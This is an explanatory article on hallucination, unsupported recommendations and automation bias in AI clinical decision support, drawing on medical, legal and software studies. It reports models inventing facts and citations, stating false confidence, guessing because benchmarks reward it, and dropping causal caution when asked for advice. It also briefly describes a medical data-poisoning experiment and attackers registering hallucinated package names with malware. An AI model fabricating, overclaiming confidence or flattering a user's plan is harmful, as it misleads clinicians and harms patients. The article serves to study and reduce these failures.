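# Hallucination, Unsupported Recommendations and Automation Bias in AI Decision Support, and What Human Oversight Does About Them

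## What AI decision support is and where it can go wrong

AI decision support is software that gives information, a score or a recommendation to a person who then makes the decision. That person may be a doctor choosing a drug, a caseworker ruling on a benefit claim or a military officer deciding whether to approve a strike. Such advice can do harm in three ways. The software may produce false or made-up statements, called hallucinations. It may recommend something that its stated evidence, or the facts of the case, do not justify. And people may accept wrong advice that they had the means to reject, because they give automated advice too much weight, a tendency called automation bias. The standard safeguard against all three is the person receiving the advice, so much depends on how well people catch bad advice. Most of the controlled evidence on this comes from medicine.

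Under full automation, the software's output takes effect by itself, as when an insulin pump adjusts its own dose. A screen that proposes a dose for a nurse to enter is decision support. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), covers tools ranging from reminders to ranked lists of treatments. Under the guidance, software counts as support if its maker does not intend it to "replace or direct" the health professional's judgement, and if the professional can independently review the basis for the advice.

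Both of those conditions concern intent, but if a doctor signs every suggestion without reading it, the software is in practice making the decisions. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes the clinician's role as shifting from decision-maker to AI reviewer, the "final filter" for what the software produces. It adds that this arrangement assumes people review effectively and consistently, which they sometimes do not.

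In an invented case, a 78-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart and so raises her risk of stroke. A blood thinner lowers that risk but makes serious bleeding more likely. The kidneys clear many of these drugs, so the right dose depends partly on how well hers work. Her doctor consults an AI assistant with access to her record. The assistant recommends a reduced dose and gives two reasons: a recent test shows poor kidney function, and a national guideline advises the reduced dose for such patients. The doctor can sign the prescription, change it or reject it.

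People could realistically ask an AI system questions of this kind. Willson, Thind and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that the 2025 US guidelines on regional anaesthesia for patients taking blood thinners introduced complex, patient-specific rules on when to stop and restart the drugs.

Two arrangements for oversight recur in the literature:

- **Human in the loop:** no decision takes effect until a person approves it. The pharmacy receives nothing until the doctor signs.
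- **Human on the loop:** the system acts unless a monitoring person intervenes. The prescription goes out by itself unless the doctor, watching a list of outgoing orders, stops it.

### Scores and prose

A predictive model takes a fixed set of inputs and returns a number or a label, such as a patient's risk of sepsis or a mark on an X-ray where there may be a tumour. For the woman with atrial fibrillation, it might return only her yearly risk of stroke.

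A large language model is trained on huge quantities of text and writes its advice in prose. It is harder to test than conventional medical prediction tools. The 2026 review *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI* explains that established standards for judging those tools assume defined inputs and outputs. A language model's answer, however, depends on the wording of the question, the surrounding context and settings such as temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. The same patient may therefore get different advice on different days. Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*. They gave six models four short hospital cases, each in five separate sessions, and asked for a choice between two options, such as whether or not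 to restart a blood thinner. They picked decisions with no single correct answer, which are common in patient care. A reviewer often cannot mark advice on such decisions right or wrong, but can still check whether it follows from the reasons given.

Some language models answer only from what they learned in training. Others use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search first finds relevant documents and the model answers from them, usually with citations. *A multi-query, multimodal, receiver-augmented solution to extract contemporary cardiology guideline information* (2025) describes one such system, which uses European cardiology guidelines and supports its recommendations with quotes from them. It answered 73.5% of 306 exam-style questions correctly, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the scores matter less than the design, which in principle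 lets the doctor check the advice against the quoted passage.

American clinicians have taken up these tools quickly. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (October 2026) reports that monthly active users of OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering platform, rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. It also reports that 51.9% of the 270 million queries concerned clinical decisions. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a summary of the same research by the French-language site iamedicale, adds that between 35% and 88% of questions, depending on the specialty, fell outside the doctor's own field. The research measured use, not accuracy, and three of the researchers work for OpenEvidence. Broader surveys give higher figures that are harder to interpret. For example, the American Medical Association's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*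 (March 2026) covers AI use of every kind, including paperwork and scheduling.

### From control rooms to clinics

Worry about people supervising machines is much older than language models and comes from research on aircraft cockpits and on process plants, where an operator in a control room watches an automatic system run. In the classic paper on the problem, *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers tend to regard the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. They then leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, along with the duty to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

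That leftover job is hard for several reasons. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may no longer be good at running the process. Operators also usually have to take over when something unusual has happened, which calls for more skill than average. An operator who has not been running the process also lacks a feel for its current state. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to develop that feel. Finally, Bainbridge, citing laboratory studies of vigilance, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

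Bainbridge's most far-reaching point was that operators cannot verify a computer's decisions in real time when the plant installed it because it decides better than they do, taking in more variables, faster. They can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear what the operator should judge by. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge concluded. As a partial remedy, she proposed that the computer use methods, and work at a speed, that the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient.

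It is debatable how much of this applies to a doctor at a desk. Bainbridge drew on other people's experiments and was writing about processes that can fail within seconds or minutes. The doctor with the blood thinner can open the patient's record and usually has a few minutes to do so. The half-hour limit on attention applies better to someone on the loop, watching for rare faults, than to someone who must sign each order. The checking problem seems to apply almost unchanged, particularly when doctors ask about matters outside their own field.

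Decision support in hospitals and clinics began as computer alerts, such as warnings about drug interactions or reminders that a test was due. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, used rule-based reminders before it turned to language models. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) recount in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that in 2019 and 2020 Penda built decision trees into its electronic records to give reminders for some common conditions. Within a year, during which Penda also did other quality work, adherence to guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40% to over 90%. But the rules covered few conditions and did little for diagnosis in general.

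In February 2024 Penda added a language model that commented on a visit when the clinician pressed a button. The January 2025 version runs in the background at each stage of the visit and returns a colour, a rationale and a suggested action. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it before continuing but still makes the decision. Penda had to tune the threshold for red alerts carefully, because clinicians who see too many alerts may begin to ignore them.

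Across 39,849 visits, clinicians with this later version of the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it, according to independent physicians who rated the notes. Staff of Penda and of OpenAI, which makes the model, carried out the study. Afterwards, 3.8% of patients seen with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, which was not a significant difference. Still, the drop in errors is large enough that a safeguard that made clinicians ignore the advice would lose a real benefit.

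Language models changed decision support in two ways. The first is that they will answer almost any question, including ones they handle badly, whereas a decision tree covers only the conditions it was written for. It is hard to guess which questions a model will handle badly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the performance of leading systems as "jagged", because they fail on some simple tasks while succeeding on difficult ones. So a doctor who has seen the assistant solve a hard case has limited grounds for trusting it to read a lab table.

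The other change is that the advice now comes with fluent reasons. A risk score comes with no argument, and an alert rests on a rule written and approved in advance, but a language model composes a justification for the particular patient. Because the same model produces both the advice and the justification, a mistake can come with its own supporting argument, even though the model appears to be what Bainbridge asked for, a machine whose reasoning the operator can follow. For example, the model can cite an invented kidney result that looks exactly like a real one on the screen.

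### The path from data to harm

Between the patient's record and an injury there are several steps, and each of the three hazards enters at a different one.

| Step | In the blood thinner case | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | The assistant receives the patient's record | Data are missing, wrong or hard to extract |
| Output | It states that a test shows poor kidney function | Hallucination: the record contains no such test |
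| Recommendation | It advises the reduced dose and cites a guideline | Unsupported recommendation: the guideline is real but does not advise this dose for such patients |
| Human judgement | The doctor decides whether to check, and whether to sign | Automation bias: the doctor signs although the record or the guideline would have exposed the mistake |
| Action | The patient takes the reduced dose | The dose is too low for her |
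| Harm | She has a stroke that the full dose would have prevented | |

Bad input contributes to all three hazards. *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on 80 real patients with a severely narrowed heart valve, for whom a hospital team had chosen between open surgery and valve replacement through a catheter. It measured the models' agreement with the team using Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The models scored between −0.47 and 0.22 when given the original medical reports, and between −0.02 and 0.63 when given case summaries prepared by hand, with guideline text added to the prompt. Newer models have since outperformed all of these, so the scores are dated, but the gap is still a reason to discount test results that rest on tidy, pre-written cases.

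Hallucination and unsupported recommendation overlap. Advice that rests on an invented kidney result is also unsupported, because nothing in the record justifies it. The distinction is still useful because the two errors need different checks. A clinician can catch the invented test by opening the record, but can catch the misused citation only by reading the guideline. Unsupported advice can also be right. If the woman's kidneys are failing, the reduced dose may suit her even though the assistant had no grounds for recommending it. A predictive model cannot hallucinate in this sense because it returns only a score or a label, but the score can be wrong and people can still defer to it.

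Automation bias can occur at the step of human judgement, when a person relies on the software and overlooks other evidence they had or could have got. They may act on wrong advice, or miss a problem because the software raised no flag. If the doctor opens the record and finds a kidney result that the laboratory itself got wrong, she has done what she could, and following the wrong advice is not a sign of bias. According to the FDA guidance, automation bias increases when a decision is urgent, because there is too little time to consider other information.

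A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as the invented test result on the screen. An error is a wrong decision or act, such as signing for the wrong dose. A harm is the resulting injury, such as the stroke. Hazards vary in seriousness. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) object to counting every hallucination equally, since acting on a made-up treatment protocol is quite different from relying on a made-up citation.

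*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician panel's review of 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024 with the earlier, push-button version of Penda's tool. The panel found hallucinations in 50 consultations (3.4%). In one, the model expanded "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", into "female genital circumcision". The panel also found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 consultations (7.8%), most often an inappropriate drug. At least 65 of those 115 therefore involved no hallucination that the reviewers noticed, which suggests that eliminating hallucinations would leave much of the potentially harmful advice in place.

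In 67 of the 115 cases, the harmful advice appeared, fully or partly, in the clinician's final notes. Follow-up reviews found no patient who came to harm as a result. Agweyu and colleagues report that clinicians took up 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. This is probably weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks. When the team re-examined the cases it had classed as major safety concerns, most were ones where the model had failed to object to a mistake already in the clinician's notes, and a clinician who leaves their own mistake in the final version has not necessarily deferred to the model.

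The review found no injuries in 67 cases, but that is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 4%. Clinicians used the tool in 36,670 consultations that quarter. If the sample was typical, roughly 1,700 of those consultations ended with harmful advice in the notes, and a 4% injury rate among those would mean about 70 injured patients. This figure is an upper bound, not an estimate, but a review of this size could not have ruled it out.

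## Hallucination: statements the system makes up

Hallucinations are false or made-up statements that a model presents as fact, and they are usually believable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "plausible falsehoods", which excludes gibberish. Current models rarely write gibberish, and a reviewer would notice it anyway. Plausible falsehoods are harder to notice because they look like the correct statements around them.

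Researchers call hallucinations intrinsic when they contradict a source that the user supplied, and extrinsic when they add claims that the source doesn't support. If the record of the woman with atrial fibrillation shows normal kidney function and the assistant reports it as poor, the doctor can expose the contradiction by finding one line in the record. If the record holds no kidney test and the assistant reports one anyway, the doctor has to search the whole record to confirm that the test is missing, which takes longer and leaves more room for doubt. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, a May 2026 study of summaries for newborns leaving intensive care, scores the two types separately, as "contradiction" and "unsupported assertion".

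It is hard to decide whether an inference counts as a hallucination. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* (June 2026), a model summarised phone calls about heart attack patients. One caller mentioned confusion and a history of cirrhosis, and the summary added hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver failure. The raters labelled such inferences hallucinations because nobody had stated them on the call, but did not report them as inaccurate. A sound inference is neither false nor made up, but presenting it as the caller's own diagnosis misreports what the caller said.

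### Bad data, old knowledge and omissions

An assistant can be wrong without making anything up. If a laboratory swaps two blood samples, an assistant that accurately reports the resulting kidney value is repeating the laboratory's error. The answer is harder to classify when a doctor mentions a test that does not exist and the assistant explains what the result means. The assistant took the test's name from the doctor but invented the explanation, so the explanation is a hallucination.

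Outdated knowledge also has a real source. A model whose training data predate a guideline change may give the old rule, which was once correct. The error is harder to classify when the model introduces that rule with "the current guideline advises". The rule is real, but the claim that it is current is false, and it would mislead a doctor who relied on it just as an invented rule would.

An omission leaves out something that matters, such as an allergy, without stating anything false. But an error can be both an omission and a false statement. If a model describes a chest X-ray as normal when the patient has a collapsed lung, its report leaves out a finding and is also untrue.

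The labels matter mainly because the remedies differ. Better data would fix the swapped samples and newer documents would fix the old rule, but neither would reliably stop a model from inventing a kidney result.

### Why pretraining produces errors

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate the distribution of text in a huge collection of documents. In post-training, developers adjust it to be more useful and, among other things, to hallucinate less. Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination separately for each stage. Their result on pretraining holds even if every training document is true.

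The argument connects writing valid statements to the simpler task of recognising them. Imagine a quiz in which half the items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. For each item the question is "Is this valid?" Any language model can serve as a quiz-taker, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Let E be the number of possible errors and V the number of valid statements. The rule is to mark an item valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

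share of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × (share of quiz items marked wrongly) − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often statements above the 1/E threshold appear in the model's output and how often they appear in real text.

The formula follows from the two types of quiz mistake. In the first, the model assigns an error a probability above 1/E, so it generates that error at least that often. In the second, it assigns a valid statement a probability below 1/E. A calibrated model must produce low-probability statements, taken together, about as often as they appear in real text. The valid statements among them each contribute at most 1/E of the model's output, or at most V/E in total, so errors must make up the rest.

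For birthdays, V/E is tiny because there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. Pretraining also tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its training score by rescaling some of its probabilities. So if a model gets 10% of the quiz wrong, roughly 20% or more of what it generates will be errors. If it cannot tell right dates from wrong ones at all, it will get nearly half the quiz wrong, and almost every date it generates will be false.

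Hallucination happens with facts that follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other birthdays, so a model can learn it only from training data that contains it. For such facts, the error rate is at least about the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The intuition comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If many items in the sample appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all.

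The exact bound subtracts a few corrections, the largest of which is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. This is about 12 percentage points at a million examples and 1.5 at 100 million, so the bound is informative only for large training sets. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model's hallucination rate can come close to the singleton rate, so the bound is not far below the lowest achievable rate.

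In medicine, this predicts that a model will make few errors about the standard dose of a common drug, which appears in thousands of documents, and more about an interaction described in only one case report. A patient's own test results usually appear in no training document, so a model that does not get them from the patient's record can only guess.

The theory has limits. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version, by Kalai and Vempala, defines a "fact" as any statement that the source of the documents could produce. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors but assumes that the training text contains no errors, although real text contains many. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes an experiment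 in which Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a model's training data with medical misinformation. Harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, but scores on standard tests did not change.

A model can hallucinate even when the answer depends on information in the question rather than on a rare fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. Language models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes individual letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step, counted the Ds correctly.

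Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise returned "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Their bound applies to models that imitate text in a calibrated way, and post-training can move a model away from such calibrated imitation.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training does not teach models to abstain because the tests developers compete on reward guessing. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it, however unlikely it is to be right. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit. Giving a model access to search does not remove the incentive, because guessing can still raise the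 score whenever the search finds nothing useful.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold, t, in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. If a model is right with probability p, its expected score for answering is p − (1−p) × t/(1−t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right.

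The table gives the expected score for answering one question. Abstaining always scores 0.

| Chance of being right | t = 0 (usual scoring, no penalty) | t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | t = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues think it impractical to match the penalty to real-world harm in a general-purpose test, because the harm varies with the application. This is easier for a hospital choosing a tool for one job. Checking the record for a kidney test takes the doctor a minute or two, while a wrong dose could lead to a stroke, so the hospital would want the tool to have a high threshold for answering. A lower threshold may be better for a list of possible diagnoses that the doctor will investigate anyway, since a tool that abstains too often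 is of little use.

The mathematics of the incentive is hard to dispute, but it is less clear how much hallucination the incentive explains. Kalai and colleagues report no experiment in which changing the scoring made a model hallucinate less. A developer could also penalise wrong answers in its own training without waiting for public tests to change, though its model might then drop in the rankings, which is the pressure they describe.

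The rule also works only if a model's confidence tracks its accuracy. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested this on chest X-rays by asking models to state their confidence. Qwen2-VL, a small open model, stated 100% confidence in 89% of its responses, and 73.6% of those responses contained hallucinations. Gemini 3 Flash was much better calibrated, but Wang and Li still concluded that stated confidence is not a reliable safety signal.

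### What decision support adds

Unlike a general medical question, which may be one line long, a question about a patient can come with years of notes in which the same test appears many times with different results. The model has to pick out the right value, and it can choose the wrong one even though the correct answer is in the text.

*Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* (November 2025) found errors of this kind in summaries of reports on clot removal after a stroke. Of the hallucinations, 45% gave the wrong side of the body and 31% named the wrong vessel as the reopened artery. The study suggests this happens partly because the reports mention sides and vessels so often. In the summaries of heart attack calls, the model several times reported a drug as given when the doctor had only considered or prepared it, and 2 of 31 summaries put events in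 the wrong order. A full patient record is longer than a phone call or a procedure report, so it offers many more chances to confuse one value with another.

The person asking can also introduce a false detail. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 simulated cases, which physicians checked. They planted one fabricated laboratory test, sign or condition in each case and counted how often models elaborated on it. Medical Economics (2025) reports rates of up to 83% without safeguards. A cautionary instruction in the prompt lowered the rate, but not to zero.

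These models are more than a year old, and 83% is the rate at which a model hallucinates when the question already contains something false, not the rate in ordinary use. Few doctors will type in a test that does not exist, but records do contain typing errors, misremembered names and mistakes copied from earlier notes.

An invented claim can also become the basis for later advice. Suppose the assistant makes up the kidney result while summarising the record in the morning, then uses it to recommend a dose in the afternoon. A doctor who checks the dose against that result will find that it fits.

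Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MedBench v5*, measured this in conversations of several turns. They took 90 cases and made eight versions of each, withholding key evidence, delaying it, inserting a contradiction or combining these. A separate model acted as judge and compared each factual claim with the information available at that point. Three of their ratios matter most here:

- **Persistence:** the share of unsupported claims that reappear in later turns.
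- **Cross-contamination:** how often the model uses an unsupported claim as a premise for later reasoning, as a share of the opportunities to do so.
- **Dependency:** the share of the evidence behind the final conclusion that is unsupported.

In text-only cases, withholding some evidence and delaying the rest raised the share of unsupported facts only slightly, from 9% to 11% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 10% to 12% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But persistence about doubled, from 10% to 20% for Claude and from 12% to 23% for Gemini. Cross-contamination also about doubled for Gemini, from 8% to 17%, but barely changed for Claude. In cases with images, persistence for GPT-5.5 rose from 5% to 33%.

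The direction of these results is more trustworthy than the exact figures. The image results come from only 15 original cases, and Ding and colleagues found modest agreement between automatic scores and human ratings elsewhere in the benchmark (a weighted kappa of 0.32). Dependency stayed low in the text-only cases, rising from 4% to 6% for Claude and from 4% to 8% for Gemini. A reviewer who checked only the evidence in the final answer would therefore find little wrong, even where an invented claim had influenced an earlier step.

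### How often models hallucinate

The largest manual evaluation of clinical notes is by Asgari and colleagues, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (July 2026). Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences and found hallucinations in 1.47% and omissions at a rate of 3.45%. They judged 44% of the hallucinations significant, meaning these could affect diagnosis or management. The small open models that summarised stroke reports did much worse, with rates of 23–25%.

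*RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on 200 handwritten prescriptions from Indian clinics, three times each, by asking them to fill in a structured form. It scored misreadings separately from fabrications, so reading a dose of 50 as 500 does not count as a hallucination. The models averaged 2.3 to 3.7 fabrications per prescription, including 0.7 to 1.0 in the most dangerous group, which covers invented drugs and wrong active ingredients. Most of the fabrications in this group were wrong ingredients for real drugs. Indian prescriptions usually give only the brand name, so the models had to supply the ingredient from memory, and the theory of rare facts predicts errors in such cases.

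Wang and Li tested six models on 856 chest X-rays and scored them against labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports. Outside medicine, Churilov's *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) examined a hallucination that can do direct damage. Programmers install software packages by name, and language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can register the invented name and fill the package with malicious code. Churilov ran five models in April 2026 and checked the invented names against the live registries in November. About 1% of them had become real packages within six months, and one contained malware.

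| Task | Model | Rate | Measured per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prescriptions (Somil and colleagues, September 2026) | Muse Spark 1.2 | 8.8% | Value filled in |
| | GPT-5.6 | 8.9% | |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.8% | |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 16.4% | |
| Chest X-rays (Wang and Li, May 2026) | GPT-5.1 | 71.1% | Answer |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 71.2% | |
| Software packages (Churilov, November 2026) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | Package mentioned |
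| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | |
| | DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | |
| | GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | |

Stronger models released since these tests may well have lower rates, but progress has not been steady on every task. The package rates are about the same as those of the best commercial models of 2024, while DeepSeek V3.2, the open model in the test, has closed the once wide gap between open and commercial models.

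Much of the difference between the rates in the table comes from what the researchers counted, so the table does not show that models are some fifteen times as likely to hallucinate about X-rays as about software. The same errors give a far lower rate per sentence than per document. If 1.47% of sentences contain a hallucination and the errors occur independently, about half of all 50-sentence notes will contain at least one.

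Definitions of hallucination also differ. Wang and Li count omissions, which make up 30% of the hallucinations in their tally. *Trial Files* (August 2026), a study of summaries of clinical trials, counts any "fabricated, incorrect, or unsupported statement". That would include simple misreadings, which Somil and colleagues leave out.

The type of question can affect the hallucination rate more than the choice of model. GPT-5.1 hallucinated in 29.8% of answers when Wang and Li asked whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, and in 96.5% when they asked for a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that might explain the image. Such a list is meant to include conditions the patient may not have, and software that searches for the names of findings can easily count these possibilities as false claims. The 71% average therefore probably overstates how often these models would mislead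 a radiologist. Still, GPT-5.1 made errors in over a quarter of its answers to yes-or-no questions.

Abstention also makes the models harder to compare. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest package hallucination rate in the table, but it declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of requests. Its rate is the lowest of the five, at 2.2%, when measured per request instead of per package mentioned. Among the models tested on prescriptions, Muse Spark 1.2 fabricated least but also left more legible fields blank than any other. Claude Opus 5 filled in 21% of the fields that were empty on the page, compared with 7% for GPT-5.6.

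Reported rates also change as checking methods improve. An earlier version of Churilov's study relied on old lists of packages, and switching to the live registries cut every model's rate by about a fifth. Rates also usually ignore severity. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) found that individual errors by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had, on average, a low potential for harm. A hospital that wants to know how often a tool will hallucinate in its wards has little choice but to measure it there, using its own records and definition of hallucination.

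### Detecting hallucinations by asking again

A model that is guessing will often give a different answer if asked again. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) bases a detection method on this. It calls an answer a "confabulation" if it is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In the paper's example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D.

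The method samples several answers to the same question, ten in the main tests, and groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, which a language model can judge, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. The method then computes the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers are spread. In the simplest version, p is the share of answers in each group, and the entropy is the sum of −p ln p over all the groups. If all ten answers agree, the entropy is 0. If seven say G12C and three say G12D, it is 0.61, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. A system could flag or withhold an answer when the entropy is above some cut-off.

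Farquhar and colleagues split longer texts into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. A doctor could then see which statements in a summary were unstable.

Across 30 combinations of task and model, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Measuring variation in wording instead of meaning ranked the wrong answer higher 69% of the time. The models were small by current standards, so the exact figures may not apply to current models. Semantic entropy also raises false alarms, for example when some answers give a full date and others only the year.

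The main weakness of semantic entropy is that it detects disagreement among a model's answers, not falsehood. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the entropy is 0 and the answer looks as safe as a correct one. Farquhar and colleagues say that the method does not help with errors a model has learned from its training data. An outdated guideline is likely to produce the same error repeatedly, and so is a false detail in the question, because every sample starts from the same prompt.

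Comparing different models catches some of these. Wang and Li had six models vote on each X-ray finding, which cut fabrications by up to 84.8% but caused more real findings to go unreported. But models also share mistakes. Churilov found that all five models tested, from four different companies, had invented the same 104 package names. Agreement between models would make shared fabrications look more credible, and only a check against an outside source, such as the package registry or the patient's record, would expose them.

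## Unsupported recommendations: advice that its stated basis does not justify

A recommendation can be unsupported by its stated evidence, or by the facts of the case, even when every statement in the answer is true. Suppose the woman with atrial fibrillation does have poor kidney function, and the guideline reserves the reduced dose for patients who have both poor kidney function and a low body weight. The assistant reports all of this correctly and recommends the reduced dose, but her weight is normal, so the reasons it gives do not support that dose.

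Advice can also be correct even though its stated basis does not justify it, or justified but wrong. The table shows the four combinations for a recommendation of the reduced dose.

| | Adequate basis | Inadequate basis |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | The record shows poor kidney function, the guideline advises the reduced dose for such patients, and her kidneys really are failing | The assistant invents a kidney test, but her kidneys happen to be failing |
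| Wrong advice | The record and the guideline both support the reduced dose, but the laboratory swapped her blood sample and her kidneys are healthy | The assistant cites a guideline that does not advise this dose for such patients, and she needs the full dose |

Only the right-hand column contains unsupported recommendations. Checking the record and the guideline would not expose the swapped sample.

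Correct advice given on a bad basis is still hazardous because the doctor cannot tell it from wrong advice. Suppose an AI assistant recommends a reduced dose for 100 patients, each time citing a kidney test that does not exist, and 30 of them happen to have failing kidneys. The advice is right for those 30 and wrong for the other 70, and all 100 screens look alike. A hospital that checked only whether the dose was right would record 30 successes, but could not use them to judge whether the advice was right for the next patient.

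Doctors can reasonably rely on a system with an excellent record, even without good citations, if the hospital has measured that record on similar patients. But they are then trusting the system without reviewing its advice. The FDA's condition that a professional can independently review the basis for the advice means little if the stated basis is not a real one.

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for this user and the intended action. A list of links often shows only that the sources exist.

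### How advice and its basis come apart

Law offers some of the clearest examples, because lawyers must cite an authority for each proposition and anyone can read the ruling. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested AI research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two dominant legal research companies in the United States. Thomson Reuters's Westlaw tool cited a real Supreme Court case, *Robers v. United States*, for the claim that a lender who receives the collateral has got back part of the loan money. The court had ruled the opposite. In another answer, the tool presented a company's announcement about its own policy as the view of the court, which had only described the announcement. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) also said that AI tools produce reasonable-sounding text and cite real cases that do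 not support the stated principle.

A source can also be out of date. LexisNexis's tool, Lexis+ AI, answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The case it cited was still good law but described the older ruling, so a lawyer who checked only whether that case had been overturned would have missed the error. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a cited authority must not only exist but also justify the claim for the relevant jurisdiction and date. Medical guidelines raise the same problem whenever a new edition replaces an old one.

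Smaller shifts are harder to spot. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) reports answers that put the threshold for an episode of abnormally fast atrial rhythm at 175 beats per minute, where the European guideline puts it at 170. A patient at 172 would meet the guideline's threshold but not the one in the answers. Another answer raised a recommendation from Class IIa, meaning that doctors should consider a treatment, to Class I, meaning that the guideline recommends it. In both cases the topic and the guideline are right, so a doctor who skims the source may miss the error.

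A recommendation can quote the guideline accurately and still be unsupported because a fact about the patient is missing, which checking the citation would not reveal. If the woman's record contains no recent kidney test, neither dose is justified, and the supported advice is to order the test.

Advice may also rest on a correlation that does not show cause and effect. Suppose hospital data show more strokes among patients on the reduced dose. Doctors may give that dose mainly to older and sicker patients, who would have had more strokes anyway, so the data alone do not justify moving anyone to the full dose.

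Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested how language models handle such data in six business scenarios. In one, firms that had adopted AI had labour costs 15% lower on average, though they may also have differed from other firms in size and industry. Each scenario had two versions, one asking for an academic examination of the data and the other for management advice. Okumura gave each version to four leading models ten times. A response counted as cautious if it named a specific alternative explanation, such as a difference between the firms. Depending on the model, 92% to 100% of the academic responses were cautious, compared with 7% to 18% of the advisory ones. In the five scenarios where the user wanted a concrete plan or help justifying one, only 1 of 200 advisory responses was cautious.

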